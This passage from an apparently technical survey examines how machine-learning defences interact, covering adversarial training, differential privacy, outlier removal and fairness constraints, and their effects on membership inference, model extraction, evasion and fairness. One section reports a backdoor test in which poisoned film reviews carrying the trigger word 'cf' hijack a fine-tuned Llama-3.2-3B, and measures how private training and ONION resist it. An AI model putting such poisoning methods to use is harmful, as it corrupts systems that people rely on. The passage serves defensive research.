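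### A later test of outlier removal and model extraction

Waheed and colleagues used Amulet to test one of the unexplored pairs, outlier removal and model extraction. The two share no factor, so the rule doesn't predict how one affects the other. The researchers removed between 10% and 40% of the training records, retrained the model and then extracted a copy of it.

| | Owner's accuracy, nothing removed | Owner's accuracy, 40% removed | Copy's agreement, nothing removed | Copy's agreement, 40% removed |
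|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 84.6% | 77.6% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Faces | 81.4% | 78.3% | 94.6% | 93.5% |
| Clothing images | 83.5% | 75.2% | 92.9% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.7% | 70.5% | 86.5% | 83.6% |

The owner's model became less accurate on every data set, while the copy agreed with it almost as often as before. Waheed and colleagues conclude that outlier removal doesn't meaningfully affect extraction, which is clearly right for the census model. On clothing images, agreement fell by about four points, which is well outside the reported error but just under the five-point threshold they generally use for a significant change. Any protection this gave came with an eight-point drop in the accuracy of the owner's model.

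It is also unclear which records they removed. They write that they discarded the records with the least influence on the model's predictions, but then attribute the loss of accuracy to removing the records with the most influence. Anyone repeating the test would need to settle this first, because discarding useless records could have very different side effects from discarding the most informative ones.

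## Adversarial training, a security defence that affects privacy and fairness

Adversarial training reduces evasion by training a model on the kind of altered records an attacker would send. Some factors in Duddu and colleagues' method suggest that this makes membership inference easier and others suggest that it does not, so only measurements can show whether it does.

### How the training moves the boundary

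Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average worst-case loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{W_1(\theta)+\dots+W_n(\theta)}{n}, \qquad W_i(\theta)=\max\big\{\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i) \;:\; \|\delta\|\le\epsilon\,\big\}$$

Finding *W*_i, the worst-case loss on training record *i*, amounts to an evasion attack on that record. The program usually can't find *W*_i exactly, so it alters the record in several small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss, and trims the alteration back to ε if it grows larger. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered records.

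Adversarial training in effect turns each training record from a point into a small box, and the whole box has to lie on the correct side of the decision boundary. This pushes the boundary away from the training records. It also requires a larger model, because there is more to fit.

The boundary can shift in favour of one class too. Suppose the income model uses a single score and there are equal numbers of low and high earners. Low earners' scores have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, while high earners' scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The boundary with the fewest errors is at −0.34. If an attacker can move anyone's score by 1, adversarial training in effect moves the means to −1 and 1, which shifts the best boundary to 0.24.

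| | Low earners misclassified | High earners misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boundary, no attack | 4.8% | 12.1% |
| Ordinary boundary, under attack | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| Adversarial boundary, no attack | 1.3% | 18.9% |
| Adversarial boundary, under attack | 10.8% | 35.2% |

The average error under attack falls from 25.3% to 23.0%, but only low earners benefit. High earners do worse with or without an attack. The example simplifies one from *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which proved that for two such classes the best robust linear classifier always makes more errors on the spread-out class and fewer on the compact one.

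### Membership inference

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, trained image classifiers with and without defences against evasion, then tried to identify which images had been used for training. Their simplest attack labels an image as a training image if the model's confidence in the true label exceeds a threshold. A second version alters the image as an evader would before checking the confidence. Half of the tested images were training images, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the result of the better attack for each model.

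| | Attack on ordinary model | Attack on adversarially trained model | Trained model's accuracy on altered training images | Its accuracy on altered new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale faces | 55.9% | 68.8% | 99.0% | 77.6% |
| Clothing images | 57.1% | 64.5% | 96.9% | 68.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 75.7% | 96.1% | 46.6% |

The last two columns explain most of the leak. The model learns to resist alterations to its training images, but much of that resistance doesn't extend to new images. On CIFAR-10, an attacker could alter each image and flag it as a training image whenever the model still classified it correctly. That rule alone would be correct about 75% of the time, compared with 56% for unaltered images.

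The leak also grew with the amount of adversarial training. When Song and colleagues used altered versions of only half the CIFAR-10 training images, the best attack was right 67% of the time. Raising ε from 2/255 to 8/255, which lets each pixel change by up to eight brightness levels instead of two, increased the attack's accuracy from 67% to 76%.

Certified defences, which train on a proven upper limit for the worst-case loss, were the one clear exception. On the clothing images, all three that the researchers tested lowered the attack's accuracy from 57% to 53% or less. These models fitted even their training images poorly, so there was little for an attacker to exploit. On the much smaller set of Yale faces, one certified defence raised the attack's accuracy to 76%. The survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) therefore overgeneralises when it presents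 the loss of privacy as applying to both empirical and certified defences.

Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proved that adversarial training can raise or lower the risk. The proof uses two classes centred at −μ and μ in every attribute, with standard deviation σ, and measures overfitting by the generalization gap. Dividing the formula for the adversarially trained model's gap by the one for the ordinary model's gap gives

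$$\frac{r_{\text{rob}}}{r_{\text{std}}} = e^{-n\epsilon(\epsilon+2\mu)/2\sigma^2} + e^{-n\epsilon(\epsilon-2\mu)/2\sigma^2} - 1$$

where *n* is the number of training records. With μ = σ = 1 and five records, training at ε = 0.5 makes the gap 5.6 times as large, while training at ε = 2 nearly eliminates it. But 2 is also the distance between the centres, so an alteration of that size could turn a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other. Nobody would want a model to ignore that.

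The number of training records matters more in practice. With 200 to 500 CIFAR-10 images and ε = 8/255, Hayes found adversarially trained models harder to attack than ordinary ones. Larger training sets made both kinds safer, but the ordinary models improved faster and were safer at the usual training-set size.

Newer work with LiRA, the stronger attack from the privacy onion experiments, hasn't settled how large the effect is. *DeMem* (2024) ran LiRA on adversarially trained models, with 128 models for each training method, and substantially reduced the leak at strict false-alarm limits with little loss of robustness. The leak therefore seems at least partly avoidable, but measuring how much of it adversarial training adds requires a comparison with ordinary models.

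*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concluded that earlier work had overstated how well LiRA works against models trained with proper precautions against overfitting. The CIFAR-10 models from 2019 correctly classified almost 100% of their unaltered training images. The 2019 result is convincing for models that fit their training data that closely, but it may be much weaker for a model whose owner stops training early.

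### Reconstruction and attribute inference

Adversarial training may make data reconstruction easier for a different reason. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, studied attacks that rebuild a recognizable face for each person a model can identify. Some defences try to prevent this by limiting what the model retains about its training images. The more effective of these defences left the model more open to evasion, and the relationship was almost perfectly linear (*R*² = 0.95). The researchers then reversed adversarial training, rewarding the model for using patterns that are predictive but fragile and meaningless to people. The share of reconstructed faces that another model could identify fell from 84% to 6.5%.

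Adversarial training pushes a model toward patterns that people can recognize, so it probably makes reconstruction easier. Duddu and colleagues list two studies that found this.

Torp and colleagues also challenge the conjecture that memorization causes such leaks. They shuffled the labels so that a model could only memorize its training images, and reconstruction failed. This evidence is limited because after shuffling, each label covers many different people, so there is no single face to recover. Their stronger evidence is that reconstruction still produced recognizable faces from models trained with more than 97% of the pixels in each image hidden.

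Nobody had studied how adversarial training affects attribute inference. The prediction rule implies that it should reduce the risk, but Waheed and colleagues found no reduction. On census records, the attack's balanced accuracy rose from 58.6% to 60.6% for race and from 65.1% to 67.4% for sex as ε increased from 0 to 0.1. Both changes are below their five-point threshold, and two points would hardly matter to an attacker. But both figures rose at each of the four steps, so there may be a small real effect.

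The results for LFW, a set of face photographs, were inconsistent. Accuracy for race rose from 67% to 72% at ε = 0.06 and fell back to 68% at 0.1, with standard errors of up to six points. Accuracy for sex dipped slightly. The defence also worked badly on these photographs. At ε = 0.1, the defended model classified 19% of altered images correctly, compared with 17% for the undefended model. On census records, the figures were 76% and 21%. The LFW test therefore provides little evidence about what successful adversarial training would do.

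### Gaps between classes

Xu and colleagues compared error rates for the ten classes in CIFAR-10. The table lists the two hardest and the two easiest for an ordinary model.

| | Error, ordinary training | Error, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

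The ordinary model got every image wrong under attack, so adversarial training gave all four classes some protection. But cats gained the least and lost the most ordinary accuracy. Every class has the same number of images, so rare classes can't explain the gap. The researchers attribute it to some classes being harder to begin with, as in the two-class example.

They call the gap negligible in ordinary training, which is debatable. Adversarial training widened the difference in error rate between cats and cars from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points, but the ordinary model already misclassified cats six times as often as cars, and that ratio barely changed.

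Images of cats also became less private. Song and colleagues' strongest attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model correctly identified training images 91% of the time for cats and 69% for cars.

A class is one of the model's possible outputs, and members of a subgroup may appear in every class, so differences in accuracy between classes do not by themselves show discrimination. Duddu and colleagues report that adversarial training increases discriminatory behaviour, but their evidence is differences between classes. Waheed and colleagues likewise cite a study of class-wise accuracy by Benz and colleagues.

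A class gap can still affect subgroups when they are unevenly spread across the classes. Suppose 30% of men and 11% of women earn over $50,000, and the error rates from the two-class example apply equally to both sexes. The ordinary model predicts high earnings for 30% of men and 14% of women, so the women's rate is 47% of the men's. Adversarial training lowers the rates to 25% and 10%, and the ratio to 40%. This makes the model less fair by demographic parity but not by equal opportunity, because it still identifies equal shares of high-earning women and high-earning men.

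Testing for discrimination therefore requires data about people. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) combines adversarial training with fairness methods on the Adult records and COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, and reports error rates separately for Black and white people.

### Narrowing the gap

Xu and colleagues proposed a remedy that starts from an adversarially trained model and measures each class's error on 300 held-out images. If a class does worse than average by more than a set margin, the method gives its errors more weight, retrains the model and repeats the check. Weighting alone didn't make a class much more robust. Giving more weight to deer images that an attacker could alter to cause a misclassification reduced those errors but caused more mistakes on unaltered deer images. A second version therefore trains the model against larger alterations to images in the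 worse-performing class.

| CIFAR-10 | Average error | Worst class | Average error under attack | Worst class under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| With new weights | 16.0% | 22.5% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| With larger alterations | 16.9% | 24.9% | 51.9% | 75.5% |
| With both | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

The new weights cut the worst class's ordinary error by 11 points while worsening the average by half a point, which seems a good trade. Using both methods protected the worst class best under attack but lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the combination improved the averages too.

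No version kept every class within the intended five points of the average on CIFAR-10. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) reported further gains from also balancing errors across the wrong classes. But *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still found the fairness of adversarially trained models "not satisfying".

Larger alterations may also reduce privacy, which error rates don't measure. Membership inference became easier as ε increased, and this remedy increases ε for the classes that are hardest to protect. Cat images were already the easiest to identify as training data.

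### Model extraction and the security label

Adversarial training can also create other security risks. Duddu and colleagues cite a study in which adversarially trained models were easier to steal. They suggest this is because such a model gives similar answers to neighbouring records, so a thief needs fewer queries to copy it. Adversarial training can also erase a watermark that the model's owner relies on.

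Waheed and colleagues extracted copies of models trained at several values of ε. They measured how often each copy agreed with its original and what share of the matching answers were correct.

| | Agreement, ε = 0.01 | Agreement, ε = 0.1 | Agreed answers correct, ε = 0.01 | Agreed answers correct, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 95.3% | 98.3% | 84.1% | 84.8% |
| Clothing images | 92.4% | 96.2% | 88.3% | 82.2% |
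| LFW faces | 87.9% | 99.7% | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 66.6% |

The copies agreed with the original models more often at the largest ε on all four data sets, although on CIFAR-10 agreement first dipped to 79%. The copies' accuracy fell on the three image sets, mainly because the originals had become less accurate. This makes the copies less useful to someone who wants a good model without paying for it, but someone rehearsing an evasion attack only needs a copy that agrees with the original, including on its mistakes.

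Waheed and colleagues conclude that adversarial training may increase the risk of extraction, but this comparison has no undefended model. Their outlier experiment included copies of undefended models, which provide a rough baseline. Against that baseline, adversarial training at ε = 0.1 raised agreement by about three points on clothing images, made little difference on CIFAR-10 and slightly lowered agreement for the census model. The 99.7% agreement for faces is suspicious because the original model was right on only 66% of ordinary photographs and 60% of altered ones. One would expect those results from a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer and is therefore easy to copy and hard to fool.

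Adversarial training belongs under security if defences are classified by purpose, but that category is a poor guide to what needs testing afterwards or who should know about the defence. An auditor using membership inference on the adversarially trained Yale model would be right 62% of the time with unaltered photographs and 69% of the time with altered ones. On the ordinary model, the same alteration makes the attack slightly less accurate. A privacy auditor therefore has to know that the security team used adversarial training in order to choose the right test.

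## Differential privacy, a privacy defence that affects security and fairness

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence a model. This affects security because the limit also applies to poisoned records. It also affects fairness, because rare groups already have few records through which to influence the model.

### The definition and the training method

Let *D* and *D*′ be two data sets that differ in one record, and let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible models,

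$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

Here ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. Elsewhere, researchers also use ε for the size of an evader's alteration. The second number, δ, is a small allowance for failure, such as one in a million.

The formula directly limits membership inference. Suppose *D* contains a woman's census record and *D*′ doesn't, and let *S* be all the models that would lead an attacker to say she was in the training data. If the attacker says this 1% of the time when she wasn't, a budget of 1 means they can say it at most 2.7% of the time when she was, ignoring δ. A budget of 8 multiplies the 1% by almost 3,000, so the limit exceeds 100% and rules out nothing. The limit applies even to a white-box attacker, because *S* is a set of models, including their parameters.

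The usual training method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which changes ordinary training as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of records and compute a separate gradient for each one.
2. Clip the gradients, shrinking any that are longer than a bound *C* to length *C*. With a bound of 1, a gradient of length 4 loses three quarters of its length, while one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
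3. Add the clipped gradients together, add random noise, divide by the batch size and update the parameters.
4. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

With *g*_i for the gradient of record *i*, *b* for the batch size and σ for the noise multiplier, the second and third steps give

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_{i\in\text{batch}} g_i\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$$

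Clipping limits how much one record can contribute, and the noise hides whether it contributed. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits for 60 passes through the data with a privacy budget of 6.23. They acknowledge that this figure excludes the privacy loss from repeated runs. Anyone who tries several settings on private data and keeps the best model has therefore used more of the privacy budget than the figure for the final run.

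### What the guarantee covers

Differential privacy protects best against membership inference, provided that the records are independent of one another. Duplicates weaken this protection, because removing one copy of a record leaves the others in place. Differential privacy also makes data reconstruction harder, because each record has less influence on the model. Duddu and colleagues found evidence that it makes attribute inference less effective too, but the study behind that evidence didn't explain why. *Truth Serum* points out that the guarantee also holds for a poisoned data set, which is useful because poisoning can make a model leak more about other people's records.

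The definition of differential privacy guarantees little protection against distribution inference, however. Reducing the share of women among 10,000 records from 50% to 45% means changing 500 records. Applying the definition once for each record gives a factor of e^(500ε), which has 218 digits at a budget of 1. The definition therefore allows an attacker to tell the two data sets apart almost every time. This is partly intentional, because a useful model has to learn about the population as a whole. As noted earlier, the noise may still hinder an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

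### A few poisons, but not many

The same arithmetic limits poisoning. If two data sets differ in *k* records, changing them one at a time gives the group-privacy bound:

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{k\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \frac{e^{k\epsilon}-1}{e^{\epsilon}-1}\,\delta$$

Suppose a trigger would produce the attacker's chosen label 1% of the time without any poisoning. At a budget of 1, and again ignoring δ, one poisoned record can raise this to at most 2.7%, and three records to at most 20%. With five records the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer constrains the attack.

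*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) derives a lower bound on the number of records an attacker must poison. It defines an attack cost that measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants. When δ is zero, dividing that cost by τ requires changing at least (ln τ)/ε records, where ε is the privacy budget. Dividing it by 100 therefore requires at least five records when ε is 1, but the bound falls to one record when ε is 8.

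Waheed and colleagues tested the protection on Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters. They adapted it to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using 67,349 training records. The attacker inserted the meaningless word "cf" into some reviews as a trigger and gave those reviews a chosen label. *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) had already proposed private training against such backdoors. The table shows how often the trigger worked and how accurate the private models were on ordinary reviews.

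| Poisoned records | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, budget 1 | Attack success, budget 8 | Accuracy, budget 1 | Accuracy, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 1.3% | 2.4% | 90.3% | 94.4% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% | 3.6% | 90.1% | 94.2% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 50.2% | 54.7% | 89.5% | 94.1% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% | 88.1% | 93.8% |

Private training almost eliminated the backdoor at 67 records, halved its success rate at 673 and barely reduced it at 3,367. A model trained on clean data without privacy was 95.8% accurate, so private training lowered accuracy by up to 7.6 points at a privacy budget of 1 and up to 2.0 points at 8. For someone worried only about this backdoor, the looser budget is clearly the better choice.

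The pattern has the shape of the group-privacy bound, as Waheed and colleagues say, but the bound can't explain the result at 67 records, where it guarantees nothing even at a budget of 1. Ma and colleagues also found more protection in their experiments than their theory predicted. In the Llama test, the model's ordinary mistakes may account for some of the apparent protection. With 67 poisoned records and a budget of 1, it misclassified 10% of ordinary reviews but gave the attacker's label to only 2% of triggered ones. If the triggered reviews all belonged to the other class, the model was already biased against the attacker's label, which would make the defence look a little better than it is.

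ONION, a defence built to stop poisoning attacks, deletes words that a language model flags as out of place. It kept the attack's success rate between 7% and 8% at every number of poisoned records tested, and lowered accuracy by about two points. It was less effective than differentially private training against 67 poisoned records but far more effective against 3,367.

### Whether clipping deserves the credit

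Gradient clipping might explain the protection against poisoning if the formal guarantee doesn't. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) observed in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* that poisoned records tend to produce gradients that are larger than those of clean records and point in different directions. In one attack on a model of shopping records, the poison's gradient was on average 7.5 times as large as a clean one, and DP-SGD reduced this ratio to 1.1.

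Further experiments tested clipping and noise separately. When an attacker added mislabelled pictures of dresses and coats, equal in number to 40% of the clean data, an ordinary classifier lost 2.8% of its accuracy and a classifier with clipping lost 1.1%. Adding noise didn't help. Against a more sophisticated attack on the same classifier, clipping was useless or slightly harmful.

Noise mattered more when the attacker wanted to change the prediction for one particular record. With a single poison, clipping cut the attack's success on the shopping model from 47% to 9%. An attacker who could add more poisons still succeeded at least 95% of the time, but needed about five instead of one, because several clipped gradients can add up to a large update. Adding noise reduced success to 7%, but the model lost three quarters of its accuracy. Waheed and colleagues cite this work as attributing the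 protection to clipping alone, which is right for random mislabelling but not for attacks with several targeted poisons.

Hong and colleagues' useful settings often had too little noise for any meaningful privacy guarantee. In the Llama test, private training worked at a privacy budget of 1, which does give a meaningful guarantee. However, Waheed and colleagues didn't test clipping without noise. Protection was similar at budgets of 1 and 8, which suggests that clipping may have provided much of it here too. Dampening the influence of unusual records can also erase an owner's watermark, a conflict that Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) record in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*.

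In *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, Oprea and Jagielski (2021) reached a much less favourable conclusion. They trained logistic regressions to distinguish handwritten threes from fives and attacked one image at a time with five mislabelled copies. Their private method added noise to the loss function and didn't clip gradients. On their scale, 0 means the defended model does as well on the target as an ordinary model without poisoning, and 1 means the defence doesn't help. The median score was 9 at a privacy budget of 2, 17 at 1 and 27 at 0.5, so privacy appeared to make poisoning much worse.

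The scale explains part of this result, because it counts errors caused by privacy as well as those caused by poison. Ma and colleagues compared private models with and without poison, and found little difference when there were few poisons. Oprea and Jagielski compared poisoned private models with ordinary ones. They argue that the cause of a misclassification doesn't matter to the person misclassified. That is a fair point for anyone deciding whether to adopt private training as a defence, but the comparison doesn't show that the attacker gained more control. Oprea and Jagielski also found that the images easiest to poison tended to be the ones private models most often got wrong, with a correlation of −0.83 between an image's poisoning error and private accuracy.

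Clipping without noise beat ordinary training in 45% to 60% of cases at three of the four bounds tested. It is a weak defence, but better than the private method, which did worse than ordinary training at every privacy budget.

### Evasion and false robustness

Private training can also make evasion easier. In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) trained networks of two designs, the standard LeNet and a custom one, on handwritten digits. They attacked both with a method that needs only the model's predicted label. The table shows how many images the attack got misclassified with alterations of length 1.

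| Noise multiplier σ | Clipping bound *C* | LeNet | Custom network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private training | None | 27.5% | 19.1% |
| 1.3 | 1 | 38.5% | 21.6% |
| 1.3 | 10 | 57.2% | 86.9% |
| 3 | 1 | 40.9% | 26.0% |
| 3 | 10 | 91.5% | 93.6% |

All the private models were easier to fool, but the clipping bound made a large difference. The noise grows in proportion to the bound, so the privacy guarantee depends on the noise multiplier, not the bound. The two custom networks with a multiplier of 1.3 therefore have the same privacy guarantee, but the attack fooled one on 22% of images and the other on 87%. When Boenisch and colleagues allowed alterations of length 2, the private models with the tight bound did slightly better than the ordinary ones.

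A different attack, which follows the gradient, made the custom network look more robust than it was. Such an attack gets stuck when many gradients are zero and the rest are erratic, even though harmful alterations exist, a problem called gradient masking. With heavy noise and a bound of 10, the gradient-based attack stopped improving after about ten steps and never fooled the custom network on every image. The label-only attack fooled those same models more easily than any others.

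*Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2020) found that private training usually made evasion easier but that some settings seemed to improve robustness. Boenisch and colleagues reproduced the apparent improvement and attribute it to gradient masking rather than real robustness. The 2020 paper also showed that private models divide the input space into smaller, more fragmented regions, so a small change to an input can move it into another class.

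Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argue that poor training settings, rather than privacy, make private models vulnerable to adversarial attacks. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a privacy budget of 2 and varied the learning rate, the size of each training step. The attack could change each pixel by up to two brightness levels.

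| | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Private, tuned for ordinary accuracy | 92.7% | 27.0% |
| Not private, tuned for ordinary accuracy | 94.6% | 55.9% |
| Private, tuned for robustness | 89.5% | 81.0% |
| Not private, tuned for robustness | 94.3% | 79.6% |

A developer who tunes only for ordinary accuracy gets a private model that is much easier to fool. Tuning for robustness closes the gap, but it lowers the private model's ordinary accuracy by three points and the non-private model's by almost nothing. Bu and Zhang also report larger advantages for private training, including 69% accuracy under a stronger attack, 16 points above a non-private model. Both models were pretrained on public data. Judging by the table, such advantages seem to depend heavily on how well the non-private model was tuned. The table's figures also come from a gradient-based attack, a type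 that masking can defeat.

Their theory explains how clipping could help, using one compact class and one spread-out class, as in the example of low and high earners in the previous section. In ordinary training, the spread-out class produces larger gradients, which move the boundary in its favour. Strong clipping makes every record's gradient the same size, which moves the boundary toward the position where the fewest people in total are misclassified under attack. As with adversarial training, this causes more errors in the spread-out class.

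### Accuracy for rare groups

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a classifier to recognize gender from 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned faces and 500 of darker-skinned ones. Training with differential privacy reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. They also trained a classifier to recognize age and compared its accuracy across 72 groups defined by age, gender and skin colour. The groups with the lowest accuracy without differential privacy lost the most when it was added, an effect they call "the poor get poorer".

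They found a similar gap in a classifier of positive and negative tweets, trained on 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. To make the task easier, they had marked 90% of the tweets with an emoji that showed the correct sentiment. The private models still lost much more accuracy on the African-American English tweets, at privacy budgets of 3.9 and 9.0.

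The clearest measurements come from experiments on handwritten digits. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cut the number of eights in the training data to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit.

| | Accuracy on twos | Accuracy on eights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99% | 97% |
| DP-SGD, budget 6.23 | 98% | 77% |

Clipping alone or noise alone left accuracy on eights at 93%, but combining them lowered it. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three eights, and a model trained on so few eights makes large errors on them, which produce long gradients. After 60 passes, gradients for eights still had an average length of about 110, compared with 11 for common digits, so clipping to length 1 removed about 99% of their length. What remains of two or three such gradients is easily lost in the noise, whereas the gradients from nearly 30 images of a common digit reinforce one another.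 The clipped gradients for eights could still add up over time if there was no noise, and unclipped ones could overcome the noise.

Training for longer didn't close the accuracy gap. Larger batches narrowed it but used more of the privacy budget. Rarity wasn't the only factor, since a differentially private classifier of plants and animals did well on reptiles despite training on few pictures of them.

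*Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) gives a formula for this kind of harm, taken from work by Esipova and colleagues. The cost of privacy to group *k* is

$$\pi_k = \text{acc}(\theta^{*};D_k) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\theta}\big[\text{acc}(\tilde\theta;D_k)\big]$$

where θ* is the most accurate ordinary model, θ̃ is a private one and *D*_k is the group's data. Unfairness is the difference in cost between groups. In the digit experiment, privacy cost eights 20 points and twos one point, a difference of 19.

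Accuracy can understate the harm in a task like income prediction. In the earlier example, an ordinary model correctly identified 66 of the 110 high earners among 1,000 women and flagged nobody else. If a private model identifies only 30, the share of high-earning women it recognizes falls from 60% to 27%, while accuracy for women falls only from 95.6% to 92.0%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured only accuracy, so their results don't show how differential privacy affects equal opportunity or demographic parity.

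Pretraining doesn't reliably remove the accuracy gap between groups. The face and species classifiers were both pretrained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and both still showed the gap after private training. The species classifier, with 27 million parameters, was also much larger than the digit model, and the researchers who trained it suspect that its size made it more sensitive to noise. High overall accuracy in a newer pretrained model, such as Bu and Zhang's, is not evidence that the model is equally accurate across groups.

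Differential privacy may also protect rare groups less well. Its formal guarantee is the same for every record, but Duddu and colleagues cite evidence that, in practice, private training gives less protection to records from rare classes.

### Exact fairness, and attempts at repair

Strict differential privacy is incompatible with perfect fairness unless the model gives everybody the same answer. When δ is zero, the group-privacy bound implies that a training procedure that could produce a model from one data set could also produce it from any other data set of the same size, however unlikely that may be. A procedure that is always exactly fair can therefore produce only models that would be fair on every possible data set. No model that predicts "yes" for some people and "no" for others meets this condition, because there is a data set in which it predicts "yes" for every high earner of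 one sex and "no" for every high earner of the other, which violates equal opportunity completely.

Cummings, Gupta and colleagues proved an impossibility result of this type in *On the Compatibility of Privacy and Fairness* (2019), but they also proved that a private learner can be approximately fair with high probability. The argument above depends on exact fairness and a δ of zero. DP-SGD uses a δ above zero, so the argument doesn't explain why the digit classifier did so badly on eights. A developer who can accept a small difference between groups still has room to make a private model fairer.

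However, the usual ways of helping rare groups are hard to combine with DP-SGD. Repeating a group's records or giving them extra weight lets one person influence the model more than the clipping bound allows, which invalidates the privacy calculation. Some fairness methods also need thousands of passes over the same data, and each pass uses up some of the privacy budget.

*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) adjusts clipping separately for each group, so that groups with larger gradients can keep more of them. This directly targets the cause of the disparity in accuracy, but the noise must be large enough to hide the biggest contribution any record can make, so a higher clipping bound for one group means more noise for everyone. The trainer also needs to know each person's group, which people may want to keep private. DPSGD-Global-Adapt,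 the method of Esipova and colleagues, avoids separate bounds by scaling most gradients by the same factor, so that larger gradients still count for more than smaller ones.

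## Fairness constraints and explanations, and what they do to privacy and security

Group fairness methods change a model so that it treats subgroups alike. Their side effects depend on which fairness measure the developer chooses, because the same income-prediction model can pass one measure and fail another.

### Two measures and three places to apply them

Demographic parity requires the model to predict high earnings at the same rate for each subgroup. Equalized odds requires equal rates among people with the same true label. With ŷ = 1 for a prediction of "over $50,000", *s* for sex and *y* for the true label, the two conditions are

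$$\Pr[\hat y=1\mid s=0]=\Pr[\hat y=1\mid s=1]$$

$$\Pr[\hat y=1\mid s=0,\,y]=\Pr[\hat y=1\mid s=1,\,y]\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

Equal opportunity requires only the *y* = 1 condition of equalized odds. The table applies the measures to two invented models and 1,000 people of each sex.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| True high earners | 300 | 110 |
| Model A, high earners flagged | 180 (60%) | 66 (60%) |
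| Model A, low earners flagged | 70 (10%) | 89 (10%) |
| Model A, everyone flagged | 250 (25%) | 155 (15.5%) |
| Model B, high earners flagged | 180 (60%) | 88 (80%) |
| Model B, low earners flagged | 70 (10%) | 162 (18%) |
| Model B, everyone flagged | 250 (25%) | 250 (25%) |

Model A satisfies equalized odds but predicts high earnings for more men, because more men are high earners. Model B satisfies demographic parity but makes more false predictions of high earnings for women.

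A developer can make a model fairer by changing the data, the training or the outputs. Reweighing changes the data by giving more weight to records from rare combinations of subgroup and label. Exponentiated gradient changes the training. It trains a series of models, adjusting the records' weights each time to correct the remaining unfairness, then picks one model at random for each prediction. Other methods keep the trained model as it is and apply a different cutoff to each subgroup's scores. Separate cutoffs require knowing each person's subgroup at the time of the decision, and Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction*, note that the law usually prohibits using a sensitive attribute explicitly in that way.

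### Equalized odds and membership inference

In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, Chang and Shokri (2020) tested whether fairness constraints make it easier to tell who was in the training data. They generated 2,500 records with two attributes each and trained small neural networks on half of them. Minority-group records with the true label "no" made up 2% of the data, so each training set contained about 25 of them. The attacker used the simple loss test described earlier, with a separate threshold for each combination of group and true label.

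The table gives the results for that smallest subgroup, with exponentiated gradient enforcing each constraint.

| | No constraint | Equalized odds | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training records | 47.8% | 81.2% | 47.4% |
| Accuracy on new records | 41.6% | 53.8% | 39.1% |
| Attack accuracy | 60.7% | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Enforcing equalized odds raised accuracy by 33 points on the subgroup's training records but by only 12 points on new ones. The model had largely memorized the training records instead of learning a pattern that applied to other people in the subgroup. Much of the fairness gain also did not carry over to new data. In a related run, the largest gap in error rates between the two groups fell from 37 points to 0.1 on the training data, but only from 43 to 28 on new data.

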